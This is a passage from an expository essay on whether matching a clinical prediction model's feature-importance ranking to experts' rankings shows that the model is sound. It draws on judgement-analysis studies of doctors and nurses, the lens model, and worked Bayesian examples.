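Defenders can reply that the choice is constrained. Every candidate has to predict about as well as the best model, and a search can only find an order of feature importance that at least one model in the Rashomon set gives.

The accuracy requirement protects the doctor from a bad model equally well whichever candidate the developer picks, so it gives him no extra reason to trust the one that matches. His trust should rest on the tests that every candidate passed.

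The requirement can also be weaker than it sounds, because when an outcome is hard to predict, a small percentage increase in error can mean a large drop in the variation the model explains. If the two uncorrelated features each correlate with the outcome at only 0.2, the best model has an error of 0.92, and a model that ignores one feature has an error of 0.96. The second model's error is only 4.3% higher, which is within a 5% limit, but it explains half as much of the variation in the outcome. A stakeholder who still isn't satisfied can ask for a wider margin. When Li and colleagues raised the margin from 5% to 20% on the synthetic data, agreement generally improved.

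The search can also pick a model that overfits, meaning it has learned chance patterns that won't recur. Fisher and colleagues warn that a model with an extreme reliance on some feature may be in the sample's Rashomon set only for this reason. A developer therefore needs to test the chosen model on patients whose data weren't used in the search.

A better reply is that the set of good models is limited, so some attempts to match an expert will fail, though these failures are more informative than the successes. If the doctor wants age ranked below lactate and no good model ranks them that way, the data conflict with his view, and he and the developer have something to investigate. If every good model already ranks them his way, the search was unnecessary. A search makes a difference only when the data allow both orders, and then a match can't be evidence for either order.

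Developers still have a good reason to select a model that matches its experts, who may know things that the data don't contain. In the pneumonia project, the doctors knew that asthmatic patients had received intensive care. People with asthma were a minority, so a model with no asthma effect would probably have been only slightly less accurate on the hospital's records, and much safer for deciding whom to send home. A developer who chose that model would be using the doctors' knowledge to settle a question that the records couldn't. The doctors' knowledge of treatment would be the reason to trust the model, and their satisfaction with its ranking would not add to that trust.

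Before matching a model to an expert's ranking of the inputs, a developer should ask why the expert prefers that ranking. A reason that colleagues can check, such as "Asthmatic patients went to intensive care," is much stronger than "Lactate has always seemed more important to me."

### Whose ranking to match

Li and colleagues point out that no single explanation can fully satisfy two stakeholders who want different rankings. They therefore search for a separate model for each stakeholder.

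The drawback on a hospital ward is that a patient's risk would depend on who was looking at the screen. The nurse's version might raise an alarm about the 81-year-old woman when the doctor's did not. The hospital would also have to validate and monitor every version. Separate models make more sense as a check. If both models flag a patient, the nurse and doctor's disagreement about features doesn't matter for that alert. If only one does, the staff know that the warning depends on a disputed weight.

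Another option is to average the experts' rankings and look for one model that matches the result. The nurse and the doctor would each get respiratory rate first, blood pressure second, and age and lactate tied for third. This ranking correlates with each of theirs at 0.95. But averaging works well here only because they agree on so much. Suppose three clinicians rank three features as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
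|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | Age | Lactate | Blood pressure |
| Clinician 2 | Lactate | Blood pressure | Age |
| Clinician 3 | Blood pressure | Age | Lactate |

Every feature has an average rank of 2, so averaging the rankings produces a three-way tie, which none of the three experts believes. A majority vote doesn't settle the order either, because two experts put age above lactate, two put lactate above blood pressure, and two put blood pressure above age.

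Averaging the experts' scores is more promising than averaging their rankings. The average of the two kidney specialists' scores weights urea and creatinine equally and has a lower error than either specialist's score. The error falls from 0.733 to 0.722 when the tests are correlated, and from 0.632 to 0.500 when they are uncorrelated and the specialists disagree more about patients. The average is the best possible score only because the example makes both tests equally predictive, but Dawes gives a more general argument. If several standardised scores all correlate positively with an outcome, their average correlates with it at least as strongly as the individual scores do on average. A hospital that mainly wants accurate predictions could therefore combine its experts' models without deciding whose ranking is right.

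Dawes also describes a public dispute that was settled with equal weights. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet that scored highest stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and all sides accepted it.

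The case is a good precedent for separating questions of fact from questions of value, but equal weights were less neutral than they look. The ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding harm in effect counted twice. The compromise was also unusually easy, because one bullet was better than the standard one in every respect. Equal weights show only that the parties could accept a result, and somebody would still have to check a clinical model's predictions.

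The remaining option is to report only the orderings that every good model shares, rather than one complete ranking. For the COMPAS score, the list would put age, priors and the charge above race and sex. For the kidney tests, it would leave the order of urea and creatinine open. Such an incomplete ranking is called a partial order, and *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) looks for one across a Rashomon set. An analyst has to compare the two features within each model, because their ranges of importance across the set can overlap even if every model ranks them in the same order. For example, every model that relies heavily on age might rely even more heavily on lactate.

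A less strict version keeps the claims that most good models support. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses language models to split a collection of explanations into separate claims, count how many explanations contain each claim, and keep those that appear in more than half. This gives a user more claims than the stricter version does, but it can hide a large minority of good models that contradict those claims.

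Some evidence supports shared orderings. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that when equally accurate models agreed more with one another, their explanations tended to be closer to the process that generated the data. But models trained on the same records can share a mistake, as the pneumonia models did about asthma. Shared orderings also depend on the chosen margin and class of models, since a wider margin includes more models and leaves fewer orderings that they all share.

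For a ward whose staff disagree, shared orderings are still the most honest thing to display, because nobody has selected them to please anyone. They are less useful for prediction than an averaged score, since a partial order doesn't give a risk estimate. They also may not rank the disputed features against each other. If some good models rank age above lactate and others do the reverse, the nurse and the doctor would learn that they can't settle their argument with the hospital's data.

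## How far clinicians agree on what matters, and why they differ

The nurse and the doctor who disagree about age and lactate are invented, and real clinicians may agree more than these two, or much less. Asking clinicians to rank the features shows only what they think they rely on. Psychologists also use judgement analysis, which estimates what people rely on from the judgements they make.

### How judgement analysis works

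An analyst writes descriptions of patients who differ on a few features (called cues) and asks a clinician to judge each one. The analyst then fits a model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the clinician's judgements from the cues. The standardised coefficients are the clinician's revealed weights. To make clinicians easier to compare, analysts often divide each weight by the sum of the weights. For example, coefficients of 0.45 for respiratory rate, 0.30 for blood pressure and 0.15 for age would give relative weights of 50%, 33% and 17%.

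The method treats the clinician as a black box, so it shares some of the difficulties of explaining software, especially when cues are correlated. If every patient with a fast heart rate also had a high temperature, an analyst couldn't tell which cue a nurse was reacting to. The analyst can prevent this by varying the cues independently, but some of the hypothetical patients will be odd. The analyst can instead use real patients, whose cues will be harder to separate.

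The number of cases is a compromise too, because clinicians get tired. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018) cites advice to use at least five cases per cue, but no more than 60 cases and six cues in one study.

*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* points out that a model can predict a clinician's judgements well without describing what the clinician was thinking. Clinicians may also judge written cases differently from real patients. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* (Yang, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) reviews earlier research on this, which had mixed results. Nine rheumatologists rated real patients and, some weeks later, written versions of the same cases, and the two sets of ratings were significantly correlated.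 But general practitioners' answers to written cases were not significantly correlated with how often they actually referred patients.

### The lens model

The theory behind the method comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A clinician can't observe whether a patient will deteriorate, only imperfect signs such as a fast heart rate. These signs, or cues, stand between the clinician and the outcome like a lens. An analyst who knows what happened to the patients can fit two models to the same cues, one predicting the outcomes and the other predicting the clinician's judgements, and compare them.

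The comparison splits the clinician's accuracy into parts. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, write the equation as

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The averages in the table come from ten medical tasks with 258 judges, analysed in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013).

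| Symbol | What it measures | Average in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| *r<sub>a</sub>* | Accuracy: the correlation between judgements and outcomes | 0.40 |
| *R<sub>e</sub>* | Predictability: how well the cues can predict the outcome | 0.67 |
| *R<sub>s</sub>* | Consistency: how well the cues predict the clinician's judgements | 0.81 |
| *G* | Knowledge: the correlation between the two models' predictions | 0.61 |

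The remaining term, *C*, covers anything the clinician knows that a weighted sum leaves out, such as a sign that matters only in combination with another. It is usually small, averaging about 0.08 across all fields.

Multiplying the averages for knowledge, predictability and consistency gives 0.33, most of the 0.40. The product would rise to 0.41 if only consistency were perfect, and to 0.54 if only knowledge were. By this rough calculation, clinicians lose more accuracy by weighting cues badly than by applying their weights inconsistently. The loss from bad weighting may be smaller than this, because the average for knowledge rises to 0.82 after Kaufmann and colleagues correct for measurement error. Also, some of the judges were psychologists estimating patients' intelligence, a very different task from those on a hospital ward.

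*G* compares predictions rather than weights, so two clinicians can both score 0.7 while relying on different cues.

### Eight doctors diagnose heart failure

Heart failure is a good test of agreement because doctors can't diagnose it from any single measurement. Hancock, Mason and Murphy (2012), in *Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations*, asked six consultant cardiologists to agree on the most important variables for diagnosing it, and the consultants chose eight. A computer combined these into 81 patient scenarios. The researchers dropped 41 that were implausible or described a healthy person, then added five repeats to the remaining 40 to check whether doctors would give the same answer twice.

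In one scenario, a 74-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department short of breath. She has no history of heart disease, can lie flat comfortably and has no ankle swelling. But her heart rate is 120, her lungs crackle, her electrocardiogram suggests a poor blood supply to the heart, and her chest X-ray shows fluid on the lungs. Her heart is a normal size. The doctor has to answer yes or no to suspected heart failure.

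Eight doctors judged all 45 scenarios: three consultants, three middle-grade doctors still in training, and two junior doctors in their first year after medical school. The table shows the average relative weights for each grade, as percentages:

| Variable | Consultants | Middle-grade | Juniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray (lungs) | 26.0 | 5.7 | 42.9 |
| Heart rate | 22.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Heart size | 13.9 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
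| Electrocardiogram | 10.7 | 12.0 | 8.1 |
| Swollen legs | 9.7 | 16.3 | 11.0 |
| Crackles in the lungs | 9.0 | 23.7 | 3.7 |
| Breathlessness lying flat | 4.9 | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| History of ischaemic heart disease | 3.4 | 22.4 | 6.0 |

The consultants' three most important variables are the middle-grade doctors' three least important. Hancock and colleagues published no rank correlations, but anyone can calculate them from these weights. For the consultants and the middle-grade doctors, the squared differences in rank add up to 150, so

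$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\times150}{8\times63}\approx-0.79$$

The middle column below shows the same calculation for the other pairs. The kappas, which measure agreement on the diagnoses themselves, are the published values.

| Pair of grades | Rank correlation of weights | Kappa for diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants and middle-grade | −0.79 | 0.47 |
| Consultants and juniors | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Middle-grade and juniors | −0.71 | 0.10 |

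The consultants and the middle-grade doctors ranked the variables in nearly opposite orders of importance, yet agreed best on who had heart failure. The junior doctors ranked the variables much as the consultants did, but agreed with them only half as well on the diagnosis. Doctors who agree about which variables matter may therefore disagree about diagnoses, and vice versa.

One reason is that a ranking omits how much evidence a doctor requires. Suppose two doctors have identical weights and so put the 40 scenarios in the same order of suspicion. One diagnoses heart failure in the top 30 and the other only in the top 10, so they agree on 20 of the 40. They would agree on 37.5% by chance, so kappa is (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2, even though the rank correlation of their weights is 1. The juniors and the consultants may have differed in this way. A ranking also omits the sizes of the weights.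 Both groups put the chest X-ray first, but it accounts for 43% of the juniors' total and 26% of the consultants'.

Conversely, doctors who give signs opposite weights will still agree on many patients if those signs tend to occur together, as with the kidney specialists who preferred different blood tests. The variables were independent in the original 81 scenarios, but dropping the implausible scenarios probably restored some of the correlation between them.

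The study is too small to show how the three grades differ in general, because each grade had only two or three doctors. The averages also hide wide variation within each grade. The consultants' kappa with one another was only 0.25, lower than their kappa with the middle-grade doctors. This odd result suggests that the comparison between grades used pooled answers, which would smooth out individual differences. Each doctor's weights are also uncertain, because they come from 40 yes-or-no answers about eight variables, four of which had three levels.

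The scenarios also had no correct answers, so nobody can say which grade weighted the variables best. Hancock and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of the method, but it does show that a high correlation between two rankings doesn't guarantee similar decisions.

### The same doctors asked two questions

A difference in how clinicians weigh features is legitimate if each is right about their own question or their own patients. It is a preference if they accept the same facts but want different things, and an error if it makes one of them predict worse.

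The best evidence that the question matters comes from Ireland, where Dwyer and colleagues asked 28 general practitioners (GPs) about chronic low back pain. All 34 cases concerned "James", a fictional 45-year-old factory worker with five years of back pain. His history stayed the same, but a bar chart showed different scores each time for his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. The GPs rated each version twice from 1 to 6, once for how severe the case was now and once for the risk of future disability. The table counts the GPs who gave each cue the most weight:

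| Cue | Present severity | Future disability |
|---|---|---|
| Current pain | 14 | 4 |
| Mobility | 10 | 4 |
| Self-esteem | 2 | 5 |
| Sleep | 2 | 4 |
| Motivation | 0 | 11 |

The people, cases and cues were the same in both columns, so the weights most likely changed because the question did. One GP gave current pain 98% of the weight when judging severity and 22% when judging future disability. Another put 71% on mobility for the first question and 63% on motivation for the second. If one had judged only severity and the other only future disability, they might have seemed to disagree about back pain when they were just answering different questions.

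The GPs also differed more about future disability than about present severity. A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar weights, found one group for severity but two for disability. Nine GPs relied mainly on mobility (41% on average) and pain (37%). The other 19 relied mainly on motivation (39%), self-esteem (28%) and sleep (18%).

These two groups were answering the same question, so they can't both be right about which cues best predict disability, at least for the same kind of patient. Their disagreement is about facts rather than perspective, and nobody has settled it. James is fictional, so nobody can check his outcome, but researchers could follow real patients to find out which group predicts better.

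### Different patients and training

A cue can also be more useful in one clinic than in another. Suppose that 80% of patients with heart failure have crackles in their lungs. In one clinic, most of the other breathless patients have asthma or anxiety, and only 10% of them have crackles, so crackles are eight times as common in patients with heart failure as in the rest. In a second clinic, most of the other patients have pneumonia, and 60% of them have crackles, so the ratio is only about 1.3. A doctor in the first clinic would be right to give crackles far more weight than a doctor in the second, but each would be wrong to use the same weight in the other's clinic.

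There is little direct evidence for this cause. The Irish GPs saw between two and 64 patients with chronic back pain a month, but Dwyer and colleagues did not test whether those numbers explained the GPs' weights. Hancock and colleagues speculate that consultants draw on experience, juniors follow protocols and middle-grade doctors do some of both, but their data can't confirm this.

*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* (Yang and Thompson, 2016) provides better evidence on training. It compares 34 experienced nurses with 63 nursing students in the north of England. On written cases, the experienced nurses gave more weight than the students to consciousness (0.259 against 0.240) and blood pressure (0.065 against 0.054), and less to respiratory rate (0.247 against 0.278). These differences are statistically significant but small,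 and they did not affect accuracy. Yang and colleagues analysed the same judgements and found that both groups' answers correlated with the outcomes at 0.55.

### Comparing nurses' weights with outcomes

This nursing study is valuable because it used real cases with known outcomes. The cases came from the records of 673 emergency admissions to a British hospital in 2000. A patient counted as "at risk" if they later died, went to intensive or high-dependency care, or needed resuscitation. The participants judged 25 cases on paper, five of them repeats, and a few days later judged the same cases on a computerised mannequin that breathed, moaned and had a bedside monitor.

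The table compares the nurses' median weights on paper with the weights that best matched the outcomes:

| Cue | Outcomes | Nurses and students |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 0.320 | 0.275 |
| Consciousness | 0.301 | 0.245 |
| Heart rate | 0.248 | 0.265 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.149 |

The cues rank similarly in the two columns, with a correlation of 0.8, but the participants gave temperature nearly three times the weight it warranted. Yang and Thompson argue that attention to a weak cue takes attention away from strong ones, and recommend showing nurses the weights that fit the outcomes. If they are right, the extra weight on temperature is an error rather than a preference, because everyone was answering the same question and nobody wants to predict deterioration badly.

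The "correct" column is less authoritative than it looks. It appears to rest on the 20 different patients in the test, and another 20 could have given noticeably different weights. Clinicians also decide whom to admit to intensive care, so the outcomes partly reflect what doctors in 2000 considered serious.

Participants' judgments followed a similar pattern with the mannequin, although they no longer gave heart rate significantly too much weight. Accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.50. Consistency hardly changed, so Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to knowledge, which dropped from 0.72 to 0.69. Participants used the cues less well when they had to get them from a monitor and a moaning mannequin, which suggests that written cases may overstate how accurate clinicians are.

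### Cues that stand in for each other

In these 20 patients, the signs of illness tended to occur together. The other four cues predicted 82% of the variation in consciousness. A nurse who watched breathing would therefore often have flagged the same patients as a nurse who watched consciousness. Their difference is legitimate in that neither would gain much by copying the other.

Correlated cues can also falsely suggest that clinicians differ or are wrong. Yang and Thompson calculated each weight from the correlation between one cue and the judgements, so the weight includes whatever that cue shares with the others. Yang and colleagues used stepwise regression, where a cue's weight reflects only what it adds to the others. They also had to leave out consciousness because it overlapped so much with the other cues. Respiratory rate had a weight of about 0.28 by the first method and 0.57 by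 the second, for the same people judging the same written cases. Choosing between these methods is much like choosing between the two versions of SHAP.

The finding about temperature may be partly an artefact of this kind. Adding temperature did not improve a model of the nurses' written judgements that already included heart rate, respiratory rate and consciousness. The nurses may have paid little attention to temperature itself. A fever often speeds up the heart, so nurses who relied on heart rate would also seem to rely on temperature.

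The regression weights also varied between participants. On paper, 62 of the 97 gave respiratory rate the most weight. With so few cases and such strong correlations, some of that variation is probably due to chance.

### What can be treated, and who should be

In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) asked 35 GPs around Plymouth how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. Each patient appeared on a portable computer, described by 13 cues. Thirty-three GPs gave usable data.

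Everyone knew that smoking raises the risk of heart disease, but 11 GPs were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers, three were more likely to, and the other 19 showed no clear effect. *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values* (Backlund, Skånér and colleagues, 2004), in which 20 GPs in Sweden thought aloud about six cases, also found that some saw smoking as a reason to treat and others as a reason not to. As with the asthma rule, ranking the inputs only by the size of their effect would have hidden this difference in direction.

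The Plymouth GPs gave several reasons for refusing smokers the drug. Some thought it would be a waste of money because smoking would do more harm than cholesterol. This is mostly a factual claim, and evidence on how much smokers benefit could show it to be wrong. Others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient stopped smoking. Evidence could also show whether that works, but it couldn't settle the ethical question of whether a doctor should use treatment as leverage. Another common view amounted to "why help someone who is unwilling to help themselves?", which is a moral preference that outcome data could not refute.

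GPs who were less likely to treat smokers also tended to be less likely to treat overweight patients (the weights they gave these two factors correlated at 0.33), which fits a general attitude to risks that patients bring on themselves. But the lower likelihood of treating overweight patients also has a practical explanation, since losing weight can lower cholesterol without a drug.

The GPs also differed in how they responded to patients' requests. Sixteen were significantly more likely to prescribe the drug when a patient asked for it, while requests had no detectable effect on the other 17. A model trained on past prescriptions would learn some mixture of these policies, and a developer who described its weights as medical knowledge would be presenting the GPs' values as facts.

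### Inconsistency

Some disagreement between clinicians is noise, because the same clinician can judge the same case differently another time. The nurses and students were fairly consistent on the five repeated cases, with a phi coefficient (a correlation for yes-or-no answers) of 0.78 on paper and 0.74 with the mannequin. In the heart-failure study, the kappa between first and repeated answers was 0.53 for consultants, 0.73 for middle-grade doctors and 1 for juniors. Each of these kappas is based on only 10 or 15 pairs of answers, so one or two changed answers would shift it a lot.

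Inconsistency limits how closely any two clinicians can agree. Kaufmann and colleagues use an average correlation of 0.73 between a medical judgement and the same person's repeat of it. If two doctors weighted the inputs identically but were each independently inconsistent to that degree, their judgements would correlate at only 0.73. Anyone measuring agreement between doctors should therefore compare it with about 0.73 rather than 1.

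The Plymouth GPs fell far below that. Their Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement among several judges that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.25. With *m* judges, this converts to an average rank correlation between pairs:

$$\bar r_s=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}=\frac{33\times0.25-1}{32}\approx0.23$$

Unless these GPs were much less consistent than most, lapses explain only part of their disagreement about whom to treat, and the rest must come from differences in policy.

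Inconsistency is the clearest case of error, because the doctor contradicts their own answer and not just a colleague's. It is also the easiest kind of error to remove. A model fitted to a person's own decisions tends to be more accurate than that person, as Kaufmann and Wittmann report, because it applies the person's weights the same way every time.

A weighted sum can fit a clinician's judgements poorly even when the clinician is consistent. On average, the five cues explained 78% of the variation in the Irish GPs' judgements of severity, but 71% of the variation in their judgements of future disability. The GPs may have applied their weights less consistently to the harder question, or they may have used a rule that a weighted sum can't represent. Dwyer and colleagues didn't repeat any cases, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

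### What doctors think they use

After the 130 cases, Evans and colleagues showed the GPs the list of cues and asked how much each had influenced their decisions, from 0 to 10. The table compares those stated weights with the revealed ones for some of the cues:

| Cue | Said they used it (of 34) | Detectable effect (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
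| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Patient's personality | 14 | 2 |

The average GP claimed to use about ten of the 13 cues, but only about four had a statistically detectable effect. The true number is probably higher than four, because the analysis would have missed some small effects. When GPs said they ignored a cue, they generally did, but their claims to use a cue were unreliable.

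Evans and colleagues think the GPs knew that blood pressure and family history matter, but found it too hard to combine so many risks in their heads. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) tested and rejected two explanations more favourable to the doctors: that they know their own weights but can't express them, and that the mismatch is an artefact of fitting linear models.

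A later article, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), suggests that the weights doctors state reflect which information they look at. Thirty GPs chose what information to see before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of each cue's influence resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not the pattern of what affected their decisions. A GP may remember always checking blood pressure and sincerely call it important, even though the reading almost never changes the prescription.

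Poor insight is an error in a doctor's account of a decision, and the decision itself may still be sound. It can make doctors who decide alike seem to disagree, and it can hide real disagreements when doctors cite the same textbook risk factors. It doesn't explain all the disagreement in Plymouth, however. The GPs' stated policies also conflicted, as 19 said they were less likely to treat smokers and 11 said they were more likely to.

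A developer who wants a model to match an expert's ranking risks matching one that the expert doesn't follow. Collecting the revealed weights as well takes little time. The doctors in the heart-failure study needed between 10 and 45 minutes for 45 scenarios. If the doctor on call ranks lactate second but it has no detectable effect on which patients he would flag, the developer should find out why before building a model around his ranking.

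## What it shows when a model's ranking matches or contradicts an expert's

Suppose the hospital compares the doctor's ranking of the features with the model's. If the two match, the model may be sound, meaning that it relies on patterns that will still hold when staff act on its warnings. But a flawed model's ranking can also match the doctor's. A match should reassure the hospital only to the extent that sound models match more often than flawed ones.

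### How much a match is worth

Say that earlier tests have left the hospital 80% confident that its model is sound. Suppose also that clinicians share a standard for which features matter, so that 90% of sound models match the doctor's ranking and only 30% of flawed ones do. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.8\times0.9}{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3}\approx0.92$$

Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would be sound, and 720 of those would match. The 200 flawed models would add another 60 matches, so 720 of the 780 matching models would be sound. Of the 220 that don't match, only 80 would be sound, or 36%.

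If clinicians don't share a standard, a match depends partly on which doctor the hospital happens to ask. Suppose that 60% of sound models and 45% of flawed ones then match:

| | Sound models that match | Flawed models that match | Probability of soundness after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| No shared standard | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

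When experts disagree about which inputs matter, a match with one expert's ranking is weaker evidence that the model is sound, and a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is flawed. One doctor's objection would make the model more likely flawed than sound if experts shared a standard, but if they don't, the hospital should still think the model is probably sound. Six such doctors would have to object independently to lower the probability that it is sound about as far. If the model's ranking matches the nurse's but not the doctor's, the two results nearly cancel out and that probability stays at about 0.80.

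These percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would need experts' rankings for many models already known to be sound or flawed. Existing studies compare experts with only a few models, but they give some idea of whether experts agree with one another and whether better models match experts' rankings more closely.

### Agreement that looks higher or lower than it is

For *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024), Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues asked a panel of oncologists to rate how relevant 27 features were to prescribing chemotherapy for pancreatic cancer, from 1 (highly relevant) to 3 (barely relevant). The paper doesn't give the size of the panel and reports at most one rating per feature, so readers can't tell whether the oncologists agreed. The researchers also derived ratings from treatment guidelines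 and compared both sets of ratings with rankings from models trained on the records of 181 patients.

Their measure, the weighted Jaccard similarity, gives a feature 3 points if a list calls it highly relevant, 2 if relevant, 1 if barely relevant and 0 if the list leaves it out. For two lists with points *x* and *y*, the similarity is

$$J=\frac{\sum_i \min(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_i \max(x_i,y_i)}$$

On a set of 14 features, the experts' ranking scored 0.82 against the guidelines. It scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against a decision tree, depending on the explanation method, and between 0.24 and 0.70 against XGBoost.

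The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Labelling all 14 features "relevant" would score 0.77 against the experts' ratings without ranking anything. The decision tree used only four to six of the features, so it could not have scored above 0.47 even if it had weighted them exactly as the experts did. The paper's tables also give two versions of the experts' ratings. Tumour grade, for instance, is highly relevant in one and barely relevant in the other. The 0.82 comes from one version, and the other would give 0.71.

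The closer match didn't come with better predictions either. On these 14 features, XGBoost was right 54% of the time and the decision tree 57%. Since 117 of the 181 patients had chemotherapy, always predicting chemotherapy would be right for 65% of them.

Chance could also explain the overlap in a study of childhood pneumonia. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, trained a model on 8,464 admissions to a hospital in Taiwan to predict which children would need intensive care within 24 hours. Three paediatricians rated the features on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The main text gives no figure for how closely the three agreed, so they could have been anywhere from nearly unanimous to sharply divided.

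The model's ten most important features and the paediatricians' ten had three in common: lowest systolic blood pressure, cardiovascular disease and neuropsychological disease. Liu and colleagues present this as support for the model. But the model used up to 41 features, and two lists of ten drawn at random from 41 would share three or more about 46% of the time.

Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, compared three models on records from two Australian hospitals. For one task, predicting which children would return to hospital within 30 days, senior health care administrators had suggested five predictors. The paper doesn't report how many administrators there were or whether they agreed. According to the paper, the top five features included one suggested predictor for logistic regression and at least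 three each for XGBoost and a neural network. The paper's list of features supports this for the neural network, but for XGBoost it shows only one clear match, or two if length of stay counts as the administrators' "stay longer than a day".

The other task was to predict deterioration in adults within eight hours. The patient's level of consciousness was the neural network's most important feature, but it wasn't in the top five for either of the other two models, where length of stay came first. Brankovic and colleagues call the overlap with clinical knowledge reasonable but inconsistent. They used a different explanation method for each model, so the differences may come from the methods as well as the models.

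### Five physicians and one dissenter

Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) show most clearly how experts disagree with one another. In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, they trained neural networks to predict death from the records of 7,537 intensive-care patients. Four internists and a cardiologist then rated the clinical relevance of 30 features from 1 to 5 without seeing the networks' rankings. Twelve of the features came from one patient's record and 18 from a ranking for the whole population.

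On the patient's 12 features, the correlations between pairs of physicians ranged from 0.49 to 0.88. The most accurate network's correlations with individual physicians ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, with a mean of 0.58. Its correlation with the physicians' average rating was higher, at 0.64, because averaging smooths out individual differences.

Physician 4 was the outlier, giving a 2 to both encephalopathy (a disorder of brain function) and lactulose enemas, while the other four physicians gave each at least a 4. When Rongali and colleagues left physician 4 out, the network's mean correlation with the physicians rose from 0.58 to 0.68. Removing the expert who disagrees most with a model will always make the model look closer to the experts as a group. Physician 4 may have been wrong, but the researchers didn't test the disputed ratings against patient outcomes.

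The study also shows whether more accurate models agreed better with the physicians. The networks in the table differ in whether they received the patient's records directly, in compressed form, or both:

| Model | AUC | Mean correlation with the five physicians | Physician 1 | Physician 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, compressed records (standard method) | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Network, compressed records (method linking diagnoses, drugs and tests) | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
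| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Network, direct records | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Network, direct records and linked compression | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

The least accurate model also had the lowest mean agreement. Among the other four, agreement hardly changed as the AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.89. A hospital would have chosen the least accurate model if it had asked only physician 4, and the most accurate if it had asked only physician 1.

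All these correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 12 features. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 would run from about 0.10 to 0.89, which is too wide to distinguish it from the 0.61 for logistic regression. The paper's abstract says that the physicians agreed significantly more with the network than with logistic regression, but the tests in the paper compare each model's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement among themselves.

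### A textbook in place of a panel

Mehari, Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, avoided the problem of disagreeing experts by taking cardiologists' rules from a single textbook, chosen for its simplicity. They acknowledge that other sources give slightly different rules. They used 20 methods to rank 117 electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements by how well they separated healthy people from patients with one of three disorders of the heart's electrical conduction. For two of the disorders, they scored each method from 0 to 100 by how many of its top five measurements appeared in the textbook's rules, with extra credit for those ranked higher.

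The textbook's rule for first-degree atrioventricular block uses one measurement, the PR interval, and all 20 methods ranked it first. Right bundle branch block involves seven measurements, and the methods scored between 10 and 93. Left bundle branch block involves 14, and no method scored above 60, with two scoring zero. About half of the methods ranked the shape of the T wave, which the heart produces as it recovers after each beat, among their top five features for left bundle branch block, although the textbook's rules for that condition don't use it.

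Mehari and colleagues grade the methods against the textbook as the correct answer. This is fair only if the models rely on the same features as cardiologists, and the models may not need to. All five models classified every test record for left bundle branch block correctly. The duration of the QRS complex (the spike of each heartbeat) is enough to separate patients with this condition from healthy people almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. A model could therefore ignore most of the 14 measurements without losing accuracy, and a faithful ranking of its features would get a low score.

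### Explanations that language models write

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models' written explanations use reasoning that experts consider relevant. Five medical experts, three cosmologists and two psychologists settled on criteria for seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis or classifying supernovae. One sepsis criterion is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. A second language model splits each explanation into separate claims and scores how well they fit the criteria.

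In the paper's example, two models both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One model's explanation is based on the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians wouldn't prioritise, while the other's is based on fever and a fast heart rate. The researchers tested six leading language models and found that models with high accuracy on a task did not necessarily give explanations that fit the experts' criteria.

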